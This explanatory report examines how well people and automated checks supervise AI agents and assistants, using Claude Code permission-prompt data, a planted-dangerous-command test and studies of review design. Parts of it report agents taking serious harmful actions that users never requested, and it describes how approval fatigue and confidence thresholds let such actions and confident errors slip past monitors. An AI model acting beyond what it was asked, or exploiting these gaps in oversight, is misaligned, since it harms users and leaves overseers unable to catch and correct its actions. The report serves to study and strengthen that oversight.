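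People use standing permissions heavily when a product offers them. In June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users of Anthropic's Claude Code had written a rule that let some shell commands (typed instructions to the computer) run without a prompt. Anthropic counts 5% who allowed every command and another 43% whose rules were nearly as broad, because they allowed any program in a language such as Python. A Python program can do almost anything its user can. Sixty-two percent of users had either turned prompts off at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts off.

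### A dangerous command among routine ones

When Claude Code asks users to approve a single action, they approve 97% of requests. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many people approve by reflex, though it accepts that most requests are probably safe. An approval rate can't show whether people notice harmful requests, so testing that requires deliberately inserting one.

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work in a test environment. The testers knew that this was a coding study and that they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage because only the text had changed.

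Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, stopped the command, with a margin of error of about two percentage points. An automated check stopped 89% of the same commands, and Anthropic then made the check the default for many Claude Code users.

Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless commands, so their false-alarm rate is unknown. If they also approved about 97% of all requests, as Claude Code's users do, they were much like Reviewer B in the earlier example, who stopped 3 of 20 harmful requests.

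The catch rate also fell during sessions, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Refusing 3% of prompts at random would stop 3% of the dangerous ones, so by then the testers were doing little better than chance.

The obvious explanation is approval fatigue, the decline in attention that comes with answering many requests. Another is that people learn what to expect. After fifty harmless prompts, even an alert person can reasonably assume that the next will be harmless too. A rest break would help a tired officer, but probably not one who has learned that the letters are usually fine.

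Some of the fall could also be due to differences in which testers were still answering prompts late in a session. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people. Testers who got through fifty prompts may have been quicker and less careful from the start. Anthropic doesn't report whether the vendor chose at random when to show the command, which would help to separate these explanations.

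### Would a loan officer do better?

The testers had little to lose, since the command didn't threaten their own files or projects. An engineer responsible for a company's live database would probably read more carefully, and an officer who has to answer for a refusal might too. This is a good reason to think 13.6% is too low for people doing their own work.

The planted command was clearly dangerous, so anyone who understood it had enough information to refuse. The loan refusal letter, by contrast, looks entirely proper. Cowork users see a readable letter instead of a line of code, so a loan officer might be better than the testers at spotting a wrong name. But the officer would probably do worse with the missing exception, because nothing on the screen suggests that it exists. A purchasing manager would have the same problem with a correct order form for a supplier that the contract rules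 out.

Anthropic also benefits when people interrupt its agent less. It reports that business users of the automated check completed about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to a program's code), and an agent that does more work is easier to sell. Anthropic published the test in the same announcement as the change of default that the test supports. This doesn't make the count of 143 wrong, but it is a reason to have the test repeated by someone with no product to sell, using commands that Anthropic did not choose.

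Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that a business runs on. People caught only one dangerous command in seven in the test, so this advice makes more sense if they pay closer attention when they know a change is important. The test did not measure whether they do.

### Harm in real sessions

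Anthropic also compared real Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, from users who had agreed to the use of their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm, and separately for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Deleting rows from a live database, for example, scored 7 for severity.

Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a harmful action of severity 7 or more that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. The rate was also higher with manual approval at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

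These percentages are shares of flagged sessions, and nobody assigned the sessions to one mode or the other at random. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, and 24 in each caused serious harm. If the safety systems flagged 381 of the manual sessions and 1,000 of the others, the harmful shares would be

24 / 381 = 6.3% and 24 / 1,000 = 2.4%

These invented counts show that two equally safe modes could produce Anthropic's figures if the safety systems flagged more harmless sessions in one of them. The users may also have differed between modes. People who work on delicate systems might keep manual approval because they are cautious, and their mistakes would do more damage. Errors in the model's grades could also explain the gap, but only if it graded the two kinds of session differently.

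So the comparison is weak evidence that the automated check is safer, but better evidence that manual approval lets serious harm through, which is consistent with the test. In those sessions, the agent did something damaging that nobody had explicitly asked for, even though the product was set to ask people first.

### How many actions are irreversible

If only a few actions can do lasting harm, an assistant could ask for approval only before those. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) sampled 998,481 tool calls made by customers' agents and used Claude to classify each one. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

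At that rate, an agent that asked only about irreversible actions would produce about 8 prompts per 1,000 calls. It would make more than 6,000 calls before reaching the fiftieth prompt, when the testers caught only about 5% of dangerous commands.

The 0.8% figure is a poor planning estimate for a lender, though. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the calls, and because the researchers sampled individual calls, jobs with many small file edits count heavily. An assistant handling a loan might make nine calls to read the file, search the policy and record the result, then one to send the letter. That would make one call in ten irreversible, and an officer handling fifty applications a day would be back to fifty prompts.

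A reversible action may also go uncorrected. The lender can correct a recorded refusal only if somebody discovers the mistake, and by then the applicant may have borrowed elsewhere at a higher rate.

The researchers found that 73% of calls appeared to have some human involvement. This figure is probably too high, because Anthropic's checks showed that Claude sometimes marked calls as having human involvement when they had none. Humans appeared to be involved in 87% of calls for the simplest tasks, but only 67% for highly complex ones. Approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, so people may supervise long, difficult jobs less closely than simple ones.

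### How experienced users supervise

More experienced Claude Code users more often let it run without manual approval, but they also interrupt it more often. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run with no manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share is over 40%. Users with around 10 sessions interrupt it in 5% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent), while more experienced users do so in about 9%.

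Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users supervise the agent. Beginners approve each action beforehand, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Anthropic therefore argues that rules requiring people to approve every action "will create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits".

The interruptions are fairly weak evidence for that argument. When Claude sorted the reasons for them, the most common was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Many interruptions therefore had little to do with preventing harm. No one knows how many harmful actions went ahead without an interruption, so the study has no catch rate for watching to compare with the tester study's catch rate for approving.

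Experience may not be the cause either. People who distrusted the agent may have stopped using it long before their 750th session, leaving a more trusting group. Experienced users also tend to attempt harder tasks, which need more input from a person. Claude Code required approval for every action by default at the time, so some users may just have taken a while to change that setting.

The researchers doubt that the pattern will carry over easily to law, medicine or finance. A programmer can run the code and see whether it works, but an officer can't test a refusal that way. Someone who sees fifty letters go out without a complaint has learned very little, because applicants who don't know about Section 4.2 have no reason to complain.

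### Reviewing the plan or reviewing each step

Claude Code can also present a plan before it starts work. Users reject 39% of plans, compared with 3% of requests for single actions. Anthropic takes this to mean that people examine plans more closely.

That is plausible, but a rejection rate has the same weakness as an approval rate. The 39% shows only that people don't approve plans automatically. Users may reject a plan because they have changed their minds, prefer another method or want to add a detail, and a plan gives them more to disagree with than a single command does. To show that plan review catches more errors, researchers would have to plant the same error in a plan and in a step, and compare how often users catch it.

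There are still good reasons to expect plan review to work better. The reviewer makes one decision instead of dozens, so they can spend longer on it. They make it before the work starts, when the plan is easy to change and they aren't in the middle of something else. They can also see how the steps fit together, which matters when each step looks harmless by itself.

For the loan, the plan might read: "Compare repayments with the ceiling in Section 4.1, recommend declining if they exceed it, send the letter, close the file." An officer could notice that the plan has no step for checking exceptions, which a prompt to approve the letter would not reveal. A plan can also show a choice with several defensible answers, such as whether to average income over three months or twelve, if the assistant includes it. In Anthropic's study, when Claude Code stopped by itself, it did so 35% of the time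 to offer the user a choice between approaches and only 11% of the time to get approval or confirmation.

A plan made at the start leaves out whatever the assistant hasn't found yet, such as the 42% repayment figure or the two payments left on the car loan. Even if an officer approves a sensible plan that includes a search for exceptions, the search could miss Section 4.2. The plan also lacks the details of each action, such as the address on the letter, and the assistant may depart from it later. If the product treats approval of the plan as permission for every step, the officer has granted a broad standing permission before seeing any results.

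The lender could combine the two by having the officer approve the plan and then confirm only the letter. The officer would get two requests per loan instead of perhaps ten, and the second would come when the figures are known. This would help with the missing exception only if the prompt showed more than the letter, such as a list of the applicant's debts with their end dates.

Claude Code users may also reject so many plans because they ask for something different each time, which makes every plan new to them. A loan officer would see nearly the same plan for every applicant, and after dozens of them might approve plans as automatically as the testers approved commands.

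## Which outputs should a person check, and for how long?

A loan officer with fifty applications a day can't read the whole policy for each one. The lender therefore has to decide how many minutes a check should take and which decisions can go out without one. This depends on how often the assistant is wrong, how long its errors take to find, and how much harm an error does after the decision letter is sent.

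*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), a paper by an independent researcher, puts these quantities into a model of checking that is simple enough to work through by hand.

### When a check is worth its time

Suppose a draft contains an error with probability *q*, and the officer checks it for *V* minutes. Lijo assumes that the officer searches steadily, with no idea where the error might be. If κ (kappa) is the average time it takes to find an error that is there, the chance of finding it within *V* minutes is

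1 − exp(−*V*/κ)

If κ is 5 minutes, the officer finds 63% of errors within 5 minutes, 86% within 10 and 95% within 15. The formula comes from the search theory B. O. Koopman developed for the US Navy in the 1940s.

An error that the officer finds takes *R* minutes to repair. An error that gets through costs *c* minutes of staff time later, for instance to answer a complaint and reopen the file. The average cost of checking a draft and dealing with its errors is therefore

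*V* + *q* × [*R* × (1 − exp(−*V*/κ)) + *c* × exp(−*V*/κ)]

One more minute of checking adds a minute to this total. It also gives the officer another chance to find the error, which would save *c* − *R* minutes. The officer should stop when the expected saving from another minute has fallen to one minute:

(*q*/κ) × exp(−*V*/κ) × (*c* − *R*) = 1

The expected saving is largest at the start, when *V* is zero. If it is below one minute even then, checking doesn't pay at all. So checking pays only when the error rate *q* exceeds

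*q*† = κ/(*c* − *R*)

and above that rate the best checking time is

*V*\* = κ ln(*q*/*q*†)

In Lijo's example, κ is 5 minutes, *R* is 10 minutes and *c* is 600 minutes, so the break-even rate *q*† is 5/590, or about 0.85%. If the assistant is wrong in 10% of files, the officer should check each one for about 12.3 minutes. A check of that length still misses some errors, so 0.85% of files go out wrong.

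### What misplaced trust costs

Suppose the assistant is still wrong in 10% of files, but the officer believes the rate is 1%. Under the formula, this officer would check each file for only 0.8 minutes, and about 8.5% of files would go out wrong. The staff time for 1,000 loan files is as follows.

| | Officer who knows the rate is 10% | Officer who believes it is 1% | No checking |
|---|---|---|---|
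| Checking | 206 hours | 14 hours | 0 hours |
| Repairing the errors found | 15 hours | 3 hours | 0 hours |
| Wrong files that go out | 8.5 | 85 | 100 |
| Dealing with those files later | 85 hours | 847 hours | 1,000 hours |
| Total | 306 hours | 864 hours | 1,000 hours |

The officer who trusts the assistant too much appears far more productive, spending 17 hours on the work instead of 221. The lender loses 558 hours overall, but those hours may fall on a complaints team whose time nobody compares with the officer's.

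Trusting the assistant too little wastes much less time than trusting it too much. In Lijo's model, an officer who underestimates the error rate by a factor of ten wastes 33.5 minutes per file, while one who overestimates it by the same factor wastes about 7. An officer who is unsure of the rate should therefore assume a high one.

Lijo applies similar accounting to the Boston Consulting Group experiment, in which GPT-4 misled consultants on a problem it handled badly. Consultants who had GPT-4 and a short introduction to prompting finished 11.5 minutes sooner than those without it, but their share of wrong answers was 24.5 percentage points higher. Dividing 11.5 minutes by 0.245 gives about 47 minutes, so GPT-4 saved time overall only if the firm could catch and undo a wrong answer in less than that. These consultants may have trusted GPT-4 too much, or seen little reason to check carefully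 in an experiment. Lijo acknowledges that the published data are not enough to tell which.

### Why a better assistant may not reduce errors

In the model, an assistant that makes fewer errors sends out fewer wrong letters only once it is very accurate.

| Assistant's error rate | Best check per file | Checking time for 1,000 files | Wrong files that go out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 206 hours | 8.5 |
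| 2% | 4.3 minutes | 72 hours | 8.5 |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 14 hours | 8.5 |
| 0.5% | None | 0 hours | 5 |

As errors become rarer, each minute of checking finds fewer of them, so a sensible officer stops sooner. The shorter check misses a larger share of the errors, which exactly offsets the fall in their number. Until the error rate falls below 0.85%, the lender saves time but applicants see no improvement.

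Applicants get help sooner when errors are easier to find. If a clearer screen cut κ from 5 minutes to 2.5, the best checking time at a 10% error rate would fall to 7.9 minutes, and only about 4 in 1,000 files would go out with errors.

The model assumes that a rare error is as easy to find as a common one, so real reviewers may do worse than it predicts. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) describes the prevalence effect, in which people looking for something rare answer "no" more often and miss more of what is there. If κ doubled to 10 minutes as the assistant's error rate fell from 10% to 2%, the break-even rate would also double, to 1.7%. About 17 wrong files in 1,000 would then go out with the more accurate assistant, compared with 8.5 with the less accurate one.

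*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites an analysis by Bastani and Cachon in which the pay needed to keep supervisors vigilant rises as AI becomes more accurate. In another example from the paper, AI triples the number of applications an agency receives and better screening halves the agency's error rate, but harmful approvals still rise by half. A lender whose assistant makes applying easier could face the same problem.

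### How many clean files before checking can stop

Once the error rate is below *q*†, the officer should stop checking. But the lender doesn't know the rate and has to estimate it by auditing files. If the true rate were exactly *q*†, the chance that *k* audited files would all be clean is (1 − *q*†)ᵏ. To be 95% confident that the rate is no higher, the lender needs this chance to be at most 5%, which requires

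*k* ≥ ln 20 / −ln(1 − *q*†) ≈ 3/*q*†

For the loan files, that means 352 audits without an error. The audits also have to be thorough, since a quick one could miss a mistake. At half an hour each, they would take 176 hours.

Even a good assistant will often fail this test. If its true error rate were 0.5%, low enough to leave its work unchecked, the chance that all 352 files would be clean is only about 17%. The lender would then need a larger sample, in which it could tolerate an error or two.

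The calculation assumes that the files are independent. Lonkar (2026) warns in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* that statements from one account or invoices from one supplier may not be. Similarly, 352 files from one branch in one week would provide little evidence about self-employed applicants elsewhere.

A clean record can also go out of date. Badagi, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assurance*, point out that a provider can update a model without the customer changing anything, and the update can alter the model's behaviour in every application that uses it. The lender would have to audit again after such an update or a change to the lending policy.

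### Where the model of checking is weak

Lijo's mathematics is standard, but it depends on strong assumptions: each draft has at most one error that matters, repairs always work, and reviewers never raise false alarms. When Lijo tried other patterns of search, the formula for the best checking time failed, but trusting the assistant too much never made the work slower or more accurate.

The assumption of steady search doesn't fit the loan refusal well. An officer who has only Section 4.1 on the screen won't find the exception in Section 4.2 by reading Section 4.1 for longer. Suppose half of the errors are of this kind. The best length for a check then falls to 8.9 minutes, because the officer can find fewer of the errors, and about 59 wrong files in 1,000 go out instead of 8.5. Extra time would help with these errors only if the officer spent it on a different document.

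The result also depends heavily on what the lender includes in *c*. A wrongly refused applicant may borrow elsewhere at a higher rate and never complain, so the mistake costs the lender almost nothing. If the lender counted the applicant's harm and *c* came to 6,000 minutes, the best check would take 23.9 minutes, and fewer than one wrong file in 1,000 would go out. The lender would need about 3,600 clean audits before it could stop checking.

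The officer may personally lose even less from a missed error. In *Delegation and Verification under AI*, Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) model workers who choose how much to delegate and how carefully to verify. They find that even rational, unbiased workers can delegate too much and check too little when their own losses differ from their employer's. For example, if a missed error causes the officer one hour of inconvenience, the officer's break-even rate is 5/50, or 10%. At that error rate, the officer has no reason to check anything, although the lender would want 12 minutes of checking per file.

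Lijo tested some of the predictions, but only on an AI reviewer. Claude Sonnet 5.5 checked short briefs containing nine figures from company filings, some with a planted mistake. The prompt counted each lookup as 3 minutes of work and each missed error as a loss of ten hours. In one comparison, 30% of the briefs contained a mistake. When the prompt gave the true error rate, the reviewer let no wrong figures through. When the prompt gave the rate as 3%, the reviewer made about seven fewer lookups per brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs. By the prompt's figures, making fewer lookups saved about 21 minutes per brief, while the missed errors lost an average of 135 minutes.

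This supports the claim that misplaced trust makes work faster and worse. However, when the reviewer knew the true error rate, it checked either everything or nothing in 96% of reviews, although under the formula it should have adjusted its effort gradually. Lijo notes that the experiment provides no direct evidence about people. Nobody has yet tested the prediction that a better assistant saves time before it reduces errors.

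### Choosing by stakes and reversibility

A lender can use a different *c* for each kind of output. Higher stakes raise *c*, which lowers the break-even rate and lengthens the best check. An internal summary that a colleague could correct in 20 minutes would have a break-even rate of 50%, so the officer could reasonably leave it unchecked. A refusal letter is harder to take back, so it is worth checking at much lower error rates.

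Stakes also vary within a file. In Lonkar's example, misreading 1,250.00 as 12,500.00 matters far more than getting one letter wrong in a paragraph of text. A program can have a good average score and still make errors in amounts, dates or minus signs, so Lonkar proposes that organisations set separate error limits for critical fields before they look at any test results. The paper is theoretical and reports no trial of the method.

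If officers check only large loans, most of the remaining errors will fall on applicants who borrow small amounts. A £500 loan carries little risk for the lender, but a wrong refusal could matter a great deal to the person who needs the money.

When reviewers can't check everything, the lender also has to consider whether they can fix what they find. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, rank answers by the following score:

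review value = risk of error × ease of repair × impact / cost of review

The test used 720 constructed answers, half of them wrong, with enough capacity to review 144. Ranking by risk alone and ranking by review value both filled the queue almost entirely with wrong answers. But the available evidence could correct about 102 of the errors in the queue ranked by review value, compared with about 43 in the queue ranked by risk alone.

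The score also kept some serious errors out of the review queue. None of the answers that overstated what their evidence covered were reviewed, because such errors are hard to repair. The missing exception in the loan file might also rank low. Park and colleagues work for a company, Tynapse. Their test used fixed rules in place of reviewers, so it doesn't show how many errors people would repair.

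### How confident errors escape a threshold

Software can also use the assistant's confidence scores to choose cases for review. It accepts answers that score above a threshold and sends the rest to a person, which is called escalation. This works only if wrong answers tend to score lower than correct ones.

Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, mostly from the AI company Scale AI, measured how well this works in READY, a framework for deciding how much review an agent needs. Sixteen systems answered 750 questions about patient records, such as whether someone developed a kidney injury after a scan, and stated their confidence. If *p* is the share of answers the software accepts, *a* the share of those that are right, and *b* the share of escalated cases that reviewers resolve correctly, then

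reliability = *p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b*

Two of the systems, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, were almost equally accurate without review, at 72.8% and 72.5%. To meet a 76% reliability target, GPT-5.4 had to send 39.2% of cases to a person, while Sonnet 5 had to send only 29.6% because its confidence was a better guide to its errors. Newer versions have since replaced both systems.

Many errors still got past the threshold. The published figures imply that the software accepted 264 of Sonnet 5's answers in the final test and that about 43 of them were wrong. Even in the half of cases where each system's confidence score was highest, 16–26% of answers were wrong. Some Gemini models gave a confidence score of 100% in up to 73% of cases, so a threshold could do little to separate their right answers from their wrong ones.

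Chatrath and colleagues did not have people review the escalated cases. They assumed that reviewers would resolve 90% of them correctly, so no threshold could raise reliability above 90%. Sonnet 5 would still have met the target if reviewers had resolved only 68% correctly, but GPT-5.4 would have needed 81%. A lender should measure how often its own officers resolve such cases correctly before relying on either figure.

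The meaning of a confidence score can also change with the instructions given to the model. Yorke (2026), in *Beyond accuracy*, had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, sort 1,200 questions to British prime ministers into 21 topics. Accuracy was similar across eight versions of the instructions, at 68–70% agreement with human coders. But when Yorke flagged every answer with a confidence score below 0.99 for review, the share flagged ranged from 0.9% to 41.0% across the eight versions.

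| For every 1,000 answers | Standard instructions | Instructions to reason step by step |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged for review | 360 | 9 |
| Accepted without review | 640 | 991 |
| Accepted but different from the human coding | About 105 | About 310 |

With step-by-step reasoning, nearly every score was close to 1, including scores for answers that differed from the human coding. This may be partly because the software could read the score from a point in the text before the final answer, so the result doesn't show that reasoning makes models overconfident. Still, a manager who added step-by-step reasoning to the prompt but left the threshold at 0.99 could lose almost all human review without noticing.

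Asking the model the same question several times is a possible alternative, since a model that is guessing might give different answers. *Confidently Wrong* (Wang, 2026) tested this with three small models answering numerical questions about company filings. When a model gave the same answer all eight times, it was wrong 15–23% of the time on the harder set of questions. Yorke's eight versions also agreed with each other, but not with the human coding, on 191 questions.

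Wang then measured how many of these confident errors a reviewer would see with time to check 20% of all answers. Choosing answers by the model's output scores caught 7–25% of the errors, while choosing at random would catch about 20%. A detector based on the model's internal activity caught 26–40%, but it had to be retrained for each task and needs access that vendors of hosted models don't usually give. Wang did not test larger models, which may behave differently.

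The loan refusal would probably be a confident error too, because the model would give the same answer whenever it received the same passages without Section 4.2.

### Random samples and limited hours

A random sample gives errors the software made with high confidence the same chance of review as any others. If the software accepts 700 of 1,000 files and an officer audits 35 of them, the officer will catch only about one in twenty of the errors among those 700. The sample is mainly useful for estimating the error rate, which the lender needs to set checking times. If 16% of accepted files were wrong, the sample would probably contain five or six errors. If only 1% were wrong, the sample would have a 70% chance of containing none, so the lender would have to combine many months of samples.

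Checked cases also help in choosing a threshold for passing cases on. In a simulation in *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), one model grades answers and passes doubtful cases to GPT-6. Using 384 labelled cases instead of 96 to set the threshold cut the typical share passed on from 32% to 13%, and the measured risk of error fell from 5.2% to 2.9%. The second check came from a model, so the figures don't measure human review.

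Once the lender has estimated the error rate of each group of files, it can divide its limited hours between the groups. Suppose that 200 of its 1,000 files have low confidence scores and an error rate of 40%, while the other 800 have an error rate of 2.5%. That makes 100 errors in all. The officers have 100 hours, and κ is 5 minutes for both groups.

| How officers spend 100 hours | Low-confidence files | Other files | Errors missed, of 100 |
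|---|---|---|---|
| Same time on every file | 6 minutes | 6 minutes | 30 |
| Only low-confidence files | 30 minutes | None | 20 |
| Best division under Lijo's model | 17 minutes | 3 minutes | 13 |

The usual threshold rule, shown in the second row, does better than equal checking but misses all 20 errors in the files it accepts. The best division leaves every file with the same remaining chance of containing an error, about 1.3%. In practice, three minutes might not be long enough to open the policy, so a lender might do better to check some of the 800 files properly and skip the others.

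*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates two ways of reviewing cases in the American food-aid programme. Staff either review only the cases that the AI flags or also carry out ordinary reviews of unflagged cases. When the AI was assumed to detect fewer errors than in the main simulation, 17 jurisdictions met the target for payment errors by reviewing only flagged cases, and 25 met it when staff also carried out ordinary reviews.

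The combined approach depended more on the reviewers' skill with flagged cases. An ordinary review could still find an error that the AI had missed, but if a reviewer failed to correct a flagged case, no one reviewed it again.

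## Which changes make reviewers better at the job?

Sending the right files to an officer helps only if the officer notices what is wrong with them. Researchers have tried to help reviewers notice problems by changing what they see and when they see it. Some changes help people resist wrong advice, but the gains are modest and aren't always replicated in later experiments. Much less evidence supports measures that managers control, such as caseloads, rotation and training.

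### Judging the file before seeing the AI's answer

An officer who records "grant" or "decline" before seeing the assistant's recommendation can't anchor on it, and has a reason to re-examine the case if the recommendation differs. Researchers call designs like this cognitive forcing functions because people have to think about the problem before they can accept an answer.

Much of this research builds on an experiment in *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021). In it, 199 online participants looked at photographs of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately, while others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see them.

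When the AI was wrong, participants with one of these three forcing designs picked the same wrong ingredient 48% of the time, compared with 64% for those who saw the suggestion immediately. They picked the right ingredient 27% of the time, compared with 8%. Participants without AI were right 49% of the time on the same questions, so forcing recovered less than half of the lost accuracy. It also didn't raise overall accuracy across the full set of questions. The three designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment can't show that answering first works better than waiting.

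In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) had 150 people in Spain read testimony about three defendants and rate each one's probability of guilt as high, medium or low. A fictitious AI agreed with the testimony in the first two cases and contradicted it in the third. Half of the participants gave their own judgment and then confirmed or changed the AI's assessment. The other half took the same steps in the opposite order.

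| Share of participants who were right | Judged first | Saw the AI first |
|---|---|---|
| Own judgment in the case the AI got wrong | 66% | 37% |
| Response to the AI's assessment in that case | 43% | 34% |
| Own judgment in both cases the AI got right | 35% | 63% |

Judging first helped people keep their own view, but most of that benefit disappeared once they saw the AI's wrong assessment, and the remaining difference was not statistically significant. Only 25 of the 150 participants ended up agreeing with the AI's error. Another 67 ended up choosing "medium", although all the testimony supported the same conclusion. A lender that uses this method could record the officer's first answer and send the file to a colleague whenever the officer changes that answer after reading the recommendation.

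With a language model, the order made little difference to doctors' overall scores. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, gave 70 American doctors a customised version of GPT-4. Doctors who consulted it from the start scored 85% on diagnostic cases, and those who answered first scored 82%, a difference that was not significant. Both groups beat the 75% that doctors scored without AI. On the final diagnosis and next steps, however, consulting the AI first was better by about 9 points. Answering first took 57 seconds longer per case on average, or 92 seconds among doctors who followed the instructions. (Only the second difference was significant.)

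GPT-4 alone scored at least as well as the doctors who used it, so more independence from it could easily reduce accuracy. The trial therefore doesn't show how many of GPT-4's errors each group would catch. Doctors who answered first pasted their answers into GPT-4 along with the case. GPT-4's list was supposed to be independent, but it contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of sampled cases, compared with 3% when GPT-4 answered first. A lender should keep the officer's answer out of the assistant's prompt, because the assistant may otherwise repeat the officer's opinion.

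Other tests have been less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites work in which forcing made automation bias worse.

*DOCUEVAL* (Zhang, Lu and Zhu, 2025) describes a system from Australia's national science agency that helps staff assess documents such as grant proposals against a list of criteria. The system hides the AI's assessment until reviewers have finished their own, then shows the two side by side and highlights the differences. For each criterion, reviewers get the AI's justification, excerpts from the document and links to the relevant policy clauses, and they can flag faulty reasoning.

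Zhang and colleagues demonstrated the system by simulating the review of one research paper. They did not test whether hiding the assessment helps people catch errors. DOCUEVAL also assesses each criterion separately and writes searches for it, which may matter more for the loan than hiding the assessment. If the lender made "exceptions to the debt ceiling" a criterion, the software would search for exceptions directly and be more likely to retrieve Section 4.2 for both the model and the officer.

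### Delays and questions

A delay before the AI's answer appears is the easiest forcing function to build. People may form their own answer while they wait, then compare it with the AI's. At 50 files a day, a 30-second wait on each would take 25 minutes of a loan officer's time. The officer could also spend the wait reading email, and the lender would then lose that time without getting a better review.

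Asking reviewers questions about a draft can direct their attention to parts of it. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, tested such questions on plans and drafts that GPT-4o wrote for office tasks. Before deciding whether to accept each draft, some of the 214 participants answered questions about the assumptions behind the plan's steps, some answered questions about what would change if a step were different, some answered both kinds, and some answered none. Three of the five tasks contained planted errors.

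Participants who looked for assumptions accepted the fewest faulty drafts, significantly fewer than those who considered what-if questions. But no group differed significantly from the people who answered no questions. Combining the two kinds of question had no clear benefit, and participants found the what-if questions more helpful even though they did worse with them.

A second analysis, which adjusts for differences between participants, complicates the result. As printed, it shows lower odds of accurate feedback for people who looked for assumptions than for people given no questions. It also reverses which tasks were harder, so there may be a coding mistake. If so, the adjusted result would favour the assumption questions. Until someone resolves this, the experiment better supports choosing one kind of question over the other than asking questions at all.

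A useful question about the loan would be "What does this refusal assume about when each debt ends?" An officer who already suspects the problem could write it. A general prompt such as "Are you sure?" would probably not lead anyone to Section 4.2.

### Evidence that is quick to check

People may accept wrong advice because checking it takes too much effort, even when an explanation is available. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) tested this idea in five studies with 731 people. Participants had to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. Some saw only its suggested exit, while others also saw its route, either highlighted on the maze or written as a list of turns.

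Highlighted routes reduced the share of wrong suggestions that people accepted in the largest maze, which took a long time to solve alone, but did not clearly reduce it in small and medium mazes. Written directions were no better than the suggestion alone, because following "left, left, up" step by step takes nearly as much work as solving the maze. People also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when correct answers earned them more money.

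This helps explain why written rationales so often fail. The officer spends time reading a paragraph about a loan and then still has to check it. The lender could instead show each figure beside the bank statement it came from, with the relevant line highlighted, and Section 4.1 beside the claim about the ceiling. The lender would need to set this up only once, and it would save the officer time on every file.

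The maze was a favourable test, though, because the AI's highlighted route ran through a wall whenever it was wrong, so anyone who looked closely could see the error. The loan refusal has no such visible flaw. A list of debts with their end dates would help an officer who remembers the exception, but highlighting Section 4.1 could make the wrong answer look better supported.

### Uncertainty and the case for each option

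An assistant that expresses uncertainty might prompt its user to check. In the meal experiment, participants who saw the AI's confidence whenever it was low did no better than those who saw only the explanation. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites more encouraging work, in which people relied less on a language model's answers when it expressed uncertainty in the first person ("I'm not sure, but…").

Reviewers can rely less on an assistant's answers without catching more of its errors. If an assistant hedged every recommendation, loan officers would either reject more good ones or learn to ignore the hedges. Hedging helps only if the assistant is less certain when it is wrong, which it probably wouldn't be in the loan example.

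When several answers are defensible, the assistant could present the strongest case for each. In Anthropic's trial, analysts mostly heard the case for one option and chose it. A loan assistant could give the reasons for averaging income over three months and for averaging it over twelve, show the repayment share each would produce, and leave the choice to the officer.

The evidence for presenting options in a balanced way is indirect. Ghosh and colleagues cite studies in which people relied less on wrong advice when the AI contrasted its choice with a plausible alternative. But the radiologists who saw five ranked diagnoses followed more wrong ones than those who saw a single diagnosis. A ranked list still puts one answer first, so a balanced presentation might do better, but this needs to be tested directly. A balanced presentation would also take longer to read, and where the policy settles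 the answer, a persuasive case for the wrong option could do harm.

### Bainbridge's argument and the loss of skill

All of these designs assume that the officer could spot the mistake by paying enough attention. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge gave a reason to doubt this in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). As Mitchell and colleagues summarise it, the more an automated system does, the less its operator practises the work or follows what is happening, so the operator is least prepared for the rare, difficult cases that most need a person.

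An officer who calculates affordability every day will probably remember the exception for debts about to end, but might not after two years of approving the assistant's calculations. *AI as Teammate* (2026) explains how this can happen: each decision to delegate may be reasonable, but together they remove the practice that maintained the skill.

The most discussed evidence comes from colonoscopy. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues of experienced doctors whose clinics had introduced AI that points out possible growths. In procedures without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, 28.4% of the time before the clinics introduced it and 22.4% of the time afterwards.

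That is a large fall, but the study compared different patients before and after, and critics noted that the two groups differed in ways that affect detection. Only 19 doctors took part. The number of adenomas found per procedure, which a real loss of skill should also have reduced, did not fall significantly. The study is a good reason to measure skill loss, but it is weak evidence of how large the loss is.

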